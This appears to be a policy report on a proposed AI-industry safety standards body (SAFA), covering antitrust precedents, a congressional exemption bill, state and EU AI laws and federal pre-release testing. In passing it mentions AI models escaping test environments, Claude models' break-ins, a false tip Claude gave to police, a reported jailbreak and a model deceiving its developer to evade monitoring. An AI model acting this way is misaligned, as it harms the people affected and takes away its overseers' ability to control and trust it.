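Two later cases concerned companies that manipulated a standards body. Hydrolevel sold a device that shut off a boiler when its water ran low, and in early 1971 it won an important customer from the dominant manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the committee responsible for the relevant part of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code. He and colleagues prepared a question to the society with the committee's chairman, who then drafted the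 official reply. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the reply to suggest that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it.

The society was liable because its volunteers had appeared to speak for it. SAFA would face the same risk if an engineer on loan from one founding company answered questions about a competitor's model on SAFA's letterhead.

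The other case, *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, concerned a vote on the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities adopt as law. A manufacturer wanted the code to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electric wires. Producers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association that publishes the code and vote against the change, which lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million, which the law tripled. The steel producers argued that they were only trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law permits. The Court rejected this defence in 1988 because they had packed a private body's meeting.

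The same ruling describes a proper process for setting standards, in which experts decide on the technical merits and procedures stop members with a financial interest from biasing the result. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic alone voted on a test that a competitor's model had to pass, they would risk a similar lawsuit. SAFA would have a much better defence if its committee had an independent majority, gave written reasons and allowed appeals.

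### The carmakers' pact on pollution

The closest historical warning about joint safety work is a case against American carmakers. From the 1950s, the big manufacturers ran a shared programme to develop pollution controls and exchanged the patents, saying it would solve the smog problem faster. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued them and their trade association, alleging that they had used the programme to avoid competing. According to the complaint, they had agreed to install new devices only on jointly set dates, and had tried to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models even though they could have fitted them a year earlier.

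The companies settled without admitting guilt, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. In October 1969 a judge approved the settlement, which barred them from agreeing to hold back pollution controls and required them to license patents without royalties.

The main problem was the carmakers' alleged promise to wait for one another, more than the research they shared. Without that promise, one of them might have won customers or impressed regulators with a cleaner engine. A SAFA rule requiring a certain safeguard in every model would set a minimum. But if SAFA barred members from advertising or introducing a better safeguard until they all had it, it would repeat the conduct the Justice Department alleged in 1969.

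### The 2004 law on standards bodies

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some protection in antitrust cases. Courts must judge their standards work under the rule of reason. If a body notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of starting the work and later loses a lawsuit over it, it has to pay only the plaintiff's actual damages instead of triple that amount. The protection also covers using a standard to check products, so it could extend to certification.

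SAFA would first have to qualify under the Act, which covers organisations whose procedures provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. A body in which three companies held all the votes would probably fail the balance requirement. If SAFA opened its committees to small developers, customers and independent experts, it would have a reasonable claim to qualify.

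The Act would protect SAFA's finances better than those of its founders, because it doesn't cover the companies that take part in writing a standard. If Google engineers helped write an illegal standard that Google stood to benefit from, Google could still owe triple damages. The Act also doesn't protect agreements on prices or on who serves which market.

The founders might get more from an older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) explains that the act gives similar protection to joint research ventures and defines them broadly enough to include many kinds of safety research. But the act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover a slowdown.

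### From a shared test to a shared slowdown

The table applies these rules to four things that SAFA's founders might do together, in order of rising risk.

| Joint action | Likely legal test | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a shared evaluation method | Rule of reason | The method suits the founders' own models |
| Exchange incident data | Rule of reason | The reports reveal release plans |
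| Issue a certificate that customers demand | Rule of reason, unless members organise a boycott | Shutting out a competitor's safe model |
| Agree to delay releases or slow training | Possibly illegal per se | The agreement itself |

A shared evaluation method is fairly safe legally if anyone can use it and each company decides for itself what to do with the results. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing as a useful form of cooperation because it avoids blind spots at individual companies. The main risk is hidden bias in the method. If a hacking test worked only with software that the three founders use, another developer could fail for reasons unrelated to safety. SAFA could reduce this risk by publishing drafts and explaining why it rejected objections.

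Incident reports can reveal commercial plans as well as safety problems. Suppose Anthropic tells Google and OpenAI that a model escaped from a test environment, that the model was due out on 3 March and that the repair will take six weeks. Knowing about the escape helps the others check their own systems. But they also learn from the release date and the delay that they have six more weeks before they face a new competitor, and they might relax their own schedules. Anthropic could send the full report to SAFA staff, who would pass on only the technical cause and the repair. With three members, removing the company's name may not hide who sent the report, so removing commercial details matters more.

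SAFA's legal risk grows as its certificate becomes more valuable. SAFA does not break the law just because customers, such as banks, decide on their own to buy only certified models. But suppose the founders agreed that Google's cloud service would carry only certified models, and SAFA refused a certificate to a small developer whose model was just as safe as theirs. That refusal would look much like the one in *Radiant Burners*, with Google in the place of the gas utilities, and the developer could make Aidan Gomez's "cartel" charge as a legal claim.

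The hardest case is an agreement to delay, which is formally a promise among competitors to keep products off the market. Felstead's June article uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the legal risk depends on the details. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until everyone knows how to fix the problem. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, and high if the companies formally agree to stop. Separate contracts with one shared auditor fall in between, because one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

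Felstead also points out that a pause needs firm promises, checks and penalties to work. These are also the best evidence that the companies have made an illegal agreement, and careful drafting can't change that.

SAFA could avoid part of the legal problem by making each company's result affect only its own model. Suppose members may not release a model that completes more than 15% of a set of hacking tasks. OpenAI's model completes 22%, so OpenAI holds it back, while Google releases a model that completes 9%. This rule looks like a product safety standard. If OpenAI's result also stopped Google from releasing its model, customers would lose a model that had passed, and the rule would look much more like a limit on output.

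Even the narrower rule carries some legal risk, because the members would still be promising not to sell a certain kind of product. The legally safest design is for SAFA to publish the result and let OpenAI decide whether to release the model, but this gives the least protection against a dangerous model because OpenAI could release it anyway.

*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests another way to limit what developers build. A professional body, comparable to the American Medical Association, could forbid its members to build unsafe AI. Courts have sometimes been more lenient towards the ethical rules of professions, and the paper argues that such a ban would have a plausible case for being judged under the rule of reason. The ban must not directly affect prices or output, and must correct a market failure such as customers' inability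 to judge what they are buying. The paper does not predict that the ban would win in court. The argument fits SAFA poorly because SAFA's members would be companies, but it might better fit an association of AI engineers.

### What a government supervisor would change

FINRA's rules can restrict competition without violating antitrust law partly because the SEC supervises FINRA. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the stock exchanges' fixed commissions, though plainly price-fixing, were immune from antitrust law because the SEC had the power to oversee them and used it. If Congress had created the supervised body that Demis Hassabis proposed, it could have argued for similar treatment. SAFA can't make that argument because the plan no longer includes a supervisor.

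The White House reportedly told the companies to agree on standards among themselves, but that would be a poor defence. In 1940, oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about their programme and gone along with it, but the Supreme Court ruled that such informal approval gave them no immunity.

Felstead argues that most of the antitrust problem would disappear if Congress required developers to stop training at a certain danger threshold, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. He sees no sign that such a law is coming soon.

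### Who could sue

The Justice Department and the FTC can both bring antitrust cases, and the Justice Department can prosecute the worst offences as crimes. Even if a friendly administration chose not to act against SAFA's founders, customers and competitors who had lost money could sue them for triple damages. State attorneys general can also sue, on behalf of their residents or under their own states' laws, and Felstead notes that federal enforcement decisions do not bind them.

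If a court found, for example, that an illegal slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, their loss would be $120 million and the damages would be three times that, or $360 million. Each company in the agreement could be liable for the whole amount, and a company that paid it could not force the others to contribute.

One such case began on 18 September 2026, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. According to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their models more slowly than they would have under competition, giving subscribers less for their money.

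The Sherman Act complaint is unusual because all its evidence is public. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that it cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The complaint treats Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer and his rivals' supportive replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which the complaint presents as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work on common safety assurances, which the complaint presents as proof of intent.

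Using the request that way seems unfair, since a company that asks the government about the law may just want to obey it. The plaintiffs also have to show more than agreement with an essay. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, and that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Four executives can think a slowdown is wise without promising each other anything about their next models. Chris Lehane confirmed that three of the companies had been working together for weeks, which helps the plaintiffs more, but the companies could have been discussing tests and audits rather than a slowdown.

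Loss will be even harder to prove. The plaintiffs sued six days after the essay appeared, too soon for subscribers to have noticed slower progress. They would have to estimate how good the models would have become without the alleged agreement. But besides damages, they have asked for an injunction, which can prevent future losses.

In their complaint, the plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They don't need to if a judge treats the alleged agreement as a limit on output, because good motives would then be no defence. They also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Antitrust law generally protects such requests.

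No ruling in the case is known as of early December. The lawsuit is about the alleged slowdown, and the name SAFA became public only six days after the suit began. But if the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs' lawyers could demand the working group's emails and minutes. Even one page about release dates could greatly help the plaintiffs, though notes about incident forms would do little harm.

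### European law

SAFA's founders also sell their models in Europe, so moving the organisation abroad or winning an American exemption would not remove the antitrust risk. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission's guidelines treat standards favourably if participation is open, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary and the standard is available to all on fair terms. A standard that three companies drafted in private would not clearly meet those conditions.

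In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in a case much like the American one from 1969. The two companies and Daimler had held technical meetings about a system that cleans diesel exhaust. The Commission found that they had agreed not to compete on cleaning it better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the agreement. The companies had not fixed prices, so the case shows that an agreement to limit technical progress can be enough to break competition law. SAFA should therefore state plainly in its standards that any member may go further and move sooner than they require.

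### The Banks and Schiff bill

A bill in Congress would make some of this cooperation lawful. Republican senator Jim Banks and Democratic senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 23 July 2026, with a matching House bill from Republican Bob Latta and Democrat George Whitesides. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Schiff's office, presents the legislation mainly as a defence against foreign adversaries distilling, or copying, American models. The office's summary of the bill cites Anthropic's discovery that Chinese laboratories had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

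The text goes well beyond distillation. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six kinds of risk. They include help with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control over a model, and AI that dangerously improves itself. The bill would exempt two kinds of cooperation on these risks from antitrust law:

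- **Sharing information or assistance.** Two or more companies could exchange warnings, data, software or staff to deal with a listed risk.
- **Delaying or limiting AI.** Companies could agree to hold back the release, training or testing of a model if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the specific risk and the planned restriction.

The companies would have to act exclusively for security, though an insubstantial part of what they did could serve another purpose. They would bear the burden of proving this in court. A company that received information would need internal controls to limit using it for anything else. The bill's definition of antitrust law includes compatible state laws, so it would also offer some protection against the states.

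The first exemption would cover much but not all of SAFA's incident reporting. It would probably not cover Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, because the tip threatened neither national security nor human control of the model. The exemption would give certificates little protection, because the bill expressly excludes boycotts carried out in the name of information sharing.

The second exemption deserves more caution. It requires notice but no approval and sets no time limit, so companies could start a delay as soon as they told the department. The department would have to keep the notice secret, so a small competitor might never learn why three larger ones had changed their plans together. The bill's explicit ban on price-fixing and dividing markets refers only to the first exemption. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a delay if the companies failed to prove their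 purpose, or if the delay was likely to increase the listed risks overall.

Felstead's March proposal had stricter conditions. It would change the law on joint research to allow limits on output linked to specific safety triggers, through a transparent, time-limited process open to review. Adding those conditions to the bill would answer many of the objections and still let companies respond to an emergency.

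Neither version is known to have left its chamber's judiciary committee. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors in the House. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but it was apparently dropped during negotiations.

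In April the administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. But after AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, it accused them of trying to shield their business from competition, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A bill limited to sharing information would therefore have a better chance than one that also allows delays.

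### The case for an exemption

Supporters argue that uncertainty about antitrust law already prevents useful cooperation. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an August article in Just Security by two people who helped develop the proposal, cites congressional testimony by Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum. Meserole said the Forum's members had been very cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. His testimony is useful evidence because it identifies a specific discussion that the companies did not have. But Meserole speaks for the companies that would benefit from the exemption, and commercial rivalry may also keep them from talking.

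The article also gives an example of a joint delay that would help the government. Suppose three companies each want to give officials 90 days to examine a new model instead of 30. None wants to do this alone, because its competitors could release their models two months earlier. If all three commit to 90 days, none is at a disadvantage, but they have agreed on when to release products.

The best precedent is in cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC told companies that antitrust law should not stop them from sharing information about cyberattacks. Congress still passed an exemption the next year because the agencies' statement did not bind private plaintiffs or states. The precedent supports sharing warnings about AI, but it gives less support to agreements to delay releases, since the 2015 law did not let software companies agree to postpone their products. Congress has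 also hesitated to make that law permanent. In February it extended the law only through September 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### The case against one

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Washington Monthly, October 2026), Hanley and Rao call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". They want to structure safety talks properly until Washington provides real leadership, which implies that useful talks can begin under current law. *Allied Tube* supports that view for technical standards, though it would not protect an agreement to slow down.

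In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout objects to immunity from collusion law, along with the companies' requests for a special AI regulator and for federal law to override state law. She argues that all three would detach AI regulation from ordinary law. An exemption from collusion law would be easier to defend if it came with stronger public duties, but the Banks and Schiff bill does not require companies to make their models any safer.

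Opponents' best argument comes from the history of standards. The steel producers in *Allied Tube* and the boiler executive in *Hydrolevel* both used safety claims against a competitor's product. Exposing what they had done took years of litigation and access to internal evidence. An exemption could have ended such a case early if the companies had written down a plausible safety reason. The bill guards against this by making companies prove their purpose, but a judge might find it hard to tell whether a company's stated fear about an AI model is real.

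### Guidance instead of a new law

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) collects antitrust experts' views on agreements to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities. The most common view was that companies need no exemption but would benefit from guidance. One expert thought a standards organisation could deal with safety effectively under existing law. Another preferred regulation before release, arguing that the major developers had shown that their incentives did not protect the public. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

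The Chamber chose the experts, quoted them without names and gave no count, so the poll offers informed opinions but does not measure the views of the whole profession. One expert suspects that *Professional Engineers* prevents judges from weighing safety against a loss of competition. If so, the agencies cannot change this by publishing guidance.

Competitors have little guidance on this at present. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chair, voted against withdrawing them. In 2026 the agencies asked for public comment on a replacement, and several organisations, including RAND, urged them to cover AI safety. The agencies had issued nothing on AI by August, and they are not known to have issued any new guidelines by early December.

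SAFA's founders could ask the federal antitrust agencies about their plan without waiting for general guidelines. Under the Justice Department's business review procedure, a company describes what it intends to do and the department says whether it currently plans to challenge the conduct. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter would not stop a private plaintiff or a state from suing, but it would show good faith and might reassure a cautious company lawyer.

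*Just Security* objects that these replies often take months, which is too slow for researchers who find a dangerous flaw and want to warn a competitor the same day. The objection is weaker for SAFA because its charter and voting rules should not change from week to week. The agencies can also move faster. In 2020 they promised to answer requests about joint projects against COVID-19 within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

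No request for a letter about SAFA has become public. To request one, the founders would have to describe who votes, what members exchange and what happens to a company that fails a test. They have not yet made any of this public.

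## How would SAFA fit with existing laws and government testing?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety duties under Californian and European law. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, around the time SAFA hopes to launch. The companies also show new models to the US government under an officially voluntary programme. SAFA has no formal role in these laws or the programme. Its standards would be most useful on outside testing and on incidents that nearly caused harm, where the laws are weakest.

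### The laws in California, New York and Brussels

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including danger thresholds, the security of unreleased models and the use of third parties to assess risks. But a company only has to describe its approach to outside assessment, and the law sets no minimum. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders were involved.

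California has no regular way to check any of this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

In March, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law. One difference could matter to SAFA. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to write detailed rules, which California's agency mostly cannot, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers will pay for the office. Earlier drafts of the act also required third-party audits, but legislators dropped them from the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute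 Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The EU AI Act is stricter. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out specific steps for meeting these duties, and companies can show that they comply with the Act by following it. SAFA's three founders signed the code, while Meta refused. Signatories are expected to bring in independent evaluators before releasing a model, unless it is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. A public list of SAFA-certified auditors would make it harder for a company to claim that it could not find a qualified evaluator.

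| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Outside evaluation | Describe the approach and disclose outsiders' role | Same | Expected before release, with exceptions |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
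| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. The American fines are small by comparison, though a lawsuit by a state attorney general would also bring bad publicity.

The two American laws define a reportable incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, defined as serious harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. If someone stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft as an incident until somebody got hurt. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

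This year's break-ins by Claude models probably don't fit any of the four, because nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The false tip to the Philadelphia police doesn't fit either. The European code comes closer to covering the break-ins, since it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights.

Congress is considering a broader definition. The FRONTIER bill would require reports within 72 hours, and three of its four reporting triggers involve no actual harm, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill. SAFA could adopt similar triggers without waiting for Congress to vote.

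### The 30-day federal review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It lets a developer ask the government whether a new model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides based on the model's hacking abilities, using a classified set of benchmarks.

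The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government select together. These partners are organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure, so the 30 days may end well before the public can use the model. News reports often shorten this to 30 days before release.

Nothing in the order may be read as authorising mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary review could miss important models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. The framework also leaves out open models, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported in August. SAFA's first evaluations would probably leave out many of the same models.

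### How a voluntary review came to look like a licence

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, presumably because it could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough.

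The decision apparently came after Amazon reported a jailbreak, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. It was not based on a formal test or an agreed danger threshold. Transformer called the result the worst version of a licensing system because it was arbitrary and came after customers had begun to rely on the product.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Adam Conner (2026) says that a "de facto" licensing system has emerged. Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, which published his fuller case as *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that several steps together created a licence, though no single one did. The administration cleared a broad launch of GPT-5.6 in early July, ending OpenAI's limited release, so officials had in effect decided who could use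 the model and when. Conner does not consider OpenAI's consent truly voluntary after what had happened to Anthropic.

There is a legal objection to calling this a licence. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully require permits without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But a company would have to sue to get that protection, and Anthropic negotiated instead, while OpenAI agreed to the request. So Conner is right about how the companies now behave, even if the government would struggle to defend the system in court. The system also lacks the published criteria, deadlines and right of appeal that usually come with a licence.

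The administration finished its framework for the reviews in early August, according to the Center for American Progress, but has refused to publish it. Conner's unanswered questions include which models the framework covers and whether a participating company can still share a model with foreign governments. SAFA's founders need to know whether they can still share models because Britain's AI Security Institute tests some of them before release, and the EU's AI Office expects detailed reports.

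SAFA could not protect its members from another order like the one in June, because a certificate from a private body would not bind the Commerce Department. But officials could check the results of a recent, independent test before acting on a competitor's warning, and the company could show them those results afterwards.

### What CAISI can and cannot do

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not make the test results public or cover every frontier company. Many other leading developers have since agreed to similar testing, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The think tank would rather expand this arrangement than create a new regulator,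 because sharing models with CAISI requires no new law.

Some members of SAFA's working group doubt that CAISI has enough resources, and they have a reasonable case. CAISI had completed about 40 evaluations by May, or about two a month since the first agreements. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024, and a single long hacking test could cost five times that much. Agencies must also carry out the June order with existing funds.

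The order also gave CAISI a minor role. The NSA sets the threshold for a covered model, while the Commerce Department, through CAISI's parent agency NIST, is only one of those consulted. SAFA would therefore have to coordinate with at least two federal testers, one of which keeps its benchmarks secret.

SAFA and the government could divide the work according to who can handle the results. Federal testers can compare a model's abilities with classified knowledge of weapons and enemy hackers, which SAFA's testers may not see. SAFA could run repeatable tests that don't require classified information and check whether companies follow their own procedures. CAISI could then spend more of its time on the most dangerous models.

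### One model's path to release

In this invented example, a large developer plans to release a model to selected partners on 1 May 2027 and to the public in the United States and Europe on 1 June. The table shows what the company would have to do under current rules and what a SAFA standard would change.

| Date | Existing duty or practice | Effect of a SAFA standard |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10²⁵ operations | Duplicates it if SAFA also wants notice |
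| March | Bring in outside evaluators under the European code | Fills in the method, the access and who is qualified |
| 1 April | Offer the US government up to 30 days' access | May conflict with it over classified findings |
| 1 May | Publish a transparency report for California and New York | Duplicates it unless SAFA accepts the same document |
| 1 June | Have a model report with the EU's AI Office | Duplicates it unless SAFA accepts the same document |
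| 10 June | Discover that the model has deceived its developer; report to New York by 13 June and California by 25 June | Fills in rules for near misses but cannot replace either report |

The California report appears to be due on 1 May rather than at the public launch, because SB 53 counts a model as deployed once a third party can use it, even if the public can't. The law makes an exception for access given mainly for evaluation, so giving SAFA's testers the model in March would not make the report due. Giving it to a power company to protect its network probably would. The developer could remove details from the report for security reasons, but would have to explain the removals where possible.

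SAFA could reduce the duplication by accepting documents its members already write. One report with a section for each authority would save work and make contradictions easier to spot.

The conflict in April would be harder to solve. Suppose SAFA requires members to tell it about any serious danger found before release, and the NSA finds a new way to attack power stations with the model. If the government classified the finding, the company could not lawfully share it with SAFA. SAFA would need an exception for such cases, perhaps requiring only a notice that a classified problem exists and a later one that the government considers it fixed. Even the first notice might reveal too much.

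The two sets of thresholds could also conflict. A model might fall below SAFA's benchmark for a frontier model but still be covered under the NSA's secret benchmark. The company would then face a federal review without any SAFA test results.

After the incident in June, reporting to SAFA would not excuse the company from reporting to either state. Both states' laws let companies follow a different set of incident rules only if those rules are federal and at least equivalent to the state's own. California's law, however, counts federal guidance as federal rules, so NIST could publish SAFA's reporting rules as its own guidance and California could then recognise it. Companies that followed that guidance would meet California's reporting duty without Congress having to pass a law.

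A report to SAFA would also have less legal protection than one to California, which exempts incident reports from its public records law. That law would not cover SAFA's files because SAFA is private, but someone suing a member could ask a court to order their release.

### How a private standard becomes binding

The quickest way to make some of SAFA's rules enforceable is through SB 53, which the founders could use on the day SAFA launches. The law requires a company's framework to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and the state can fine a company that fails to follow its own framework. If OpenAI wrote in its framework that it would meet SAFA's testing standard and then skipped a required test, California's attorney general could sue. OpenAI could remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

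Legislators and regulators can also write a private standard directly into law, a practice that Roberts and Ziosi describe as widespread. Since 2010, Nevada has required businesses that accept payment cards to follow the card industry's data-security standard. A council founded by Visa, Mastercard and three competitors maintains that standard. New York's new AI office could similarly use its rulemaking power to require companies to follow a SAFA standard. It would be on safer legal ground if it adopted a particular edition, because always requiring the current version, as Nevada does, lets a private group change the law.

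SAFA could not do this as easily in Europe. Companies that follow the EU's "harmonised standards" are presumed to comply with the AI Act, but only recognised European standards organisations can write them. SAFA's founders would have to persuade those organisations to use its drafts.

A law can also reward companies that follow a standard by giving them legal protection, known as a safe harbour. In 2018 Ohio gave companies a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme followed a recognised framework. The card industry's standard counts only when combined with another framework on the state's list. A similar law for AI would give developers a strong reason to join SAFA. It would also make a weak standard more damaging, because people harmed by a certified model might lose their claim.

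Government purchasing can have much the same effect without a new statute. The US Defense Department is phasing in a rule requiring many contractors to have a cybersecurity certificate, and a private non-profit accredits the assessors who issue it. SAFA's certification of auditors could work similarly if agencies bought only models with a SAFA-approved audit. A 1995 law directs federal agencies to use private consensus standards where practical, but for its standards to qualify, SAFA would have to meet much the same tests of openness and balance as under the 2004 antitrust law.

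Insurers have made private safety tests matter before. Fire insurers backed the founding of Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 because faulty electrical equipment was costing them money, and the UL mark is still on many appliances. But fire insurers could price risk from thousands of claims, and there have been very few claims involving frontier AI. Insurers would probably start by requiring a SAFA certificate for basic cover, without knowing how large a discount it justified.

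Courts might use SAFA's standards even if no government adopted them. When someone sues a company for negligence, the judge or jury can look at industry practice to decide whether the company took reasonable care. But following industry practice isn't a complete defence. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, partly because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry might have been too slow to adopt a useful device.

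A developer that met SAFA's standard could still lose a negligence case if the standard was too low. A developer that ignored the standard would find it harder to justify that decision, even if it had never joined SAFA, so small developers could face some legal pressure to follow rules they had no part in writing.

### Would SAFA delay legislation or prepare for it?

David Sacks said publicly that he hoped an industry body would spare AI companies more intrusive regulation, and Trump now supports self-regulation. Legislators who want to avoid a difficult vote could point to SAFA as proof that the industry is dealing with the problem. Critics are already trying to prevent this. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, according to Stan.

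SAFA could also help weaken existing laws. A presidential order from December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and DWT considers the laws in California and New York prime targets. The White House has also asked Congress to override state laws on AI development. If Congress did so and left the details to SAFA, unenforceable promises would replace duties that states can enforce. This is a more serious danger than a delay to new legislation, because it would remove protections that people already have.

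SB 53 itself provides the best evidence for the opposite view, because California's legislators modeled it on companies' voluntary rules and passed it to fill the gaps in them. They noted that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not every company's reporting was consistent or sufficient, so they made frameworks compulsory. California's governor signed the law in September 2025, two years after the first company published a framework.

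SAFA might do the same for outside audits. Lawmakers can more easily require audits when qualified auditors exist and agree on what to check, so a working SAFA could remove a practical objection to the requirement that New York dropped. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, similarly argues that the June order lays the groundwork for a mandatory system despite the ban on licensing.

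The California precedent is limited because the state wrote into law practices that the companies had already accepted, kept the fines low, and gave no one the power to stop a release. SAFA would probably make modest laws on audits and incident reports more likely, but also make it easier for Washington to put off the harder decision about who can block a dangerous model.

How SAFA fits with existing laws will depend more on its founders' lobbying than on its standards. The founders could ask Congress to make SAFA's rules legally binding before overriding any state law. If they instead supported overriding state laws while SAFA remained voluntary, it would be hard to believe the claim that SAFA was meant to help prepare for legislation.

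## Do companies keep safety rules that no government enforces?

Companies often keep such rules when compliance costs little or outsiders can see a breach, and tend to neglect them otherwise. The chemical industry's main safety programme let members assess themselves for its first 12 years, and they cut pollution no faster than other firms. The nuclear operators' programme was much more successful, but a federal agency could shut their plants. So far, AI companies have behaved more like the chemical firms than the nuclear operators.

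### The case for starting without a government

Sam Altman told a conference in San Francisco on 15 September that companies should coordinate to make sure they had enough time to build AI safely, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). OpenAI confirmed its work on a standards body the same day. Altman regards accidents as unavoidable with any new technology, but hopes that reporting them openly and learning from them quickly might prevent the catastrophic ones. Companies can do this without a statute, and can warn competitors about a flaw the day they find it, whereas a federal reporting rule can take years to write.

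Companies also know more than officials about how their models work, as Thomas argued in his proposal for a supervised regulator. Rules become outdated quickly, too. Thomas thinks a framework designed for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4, and he expects the law to fall further behind technology.

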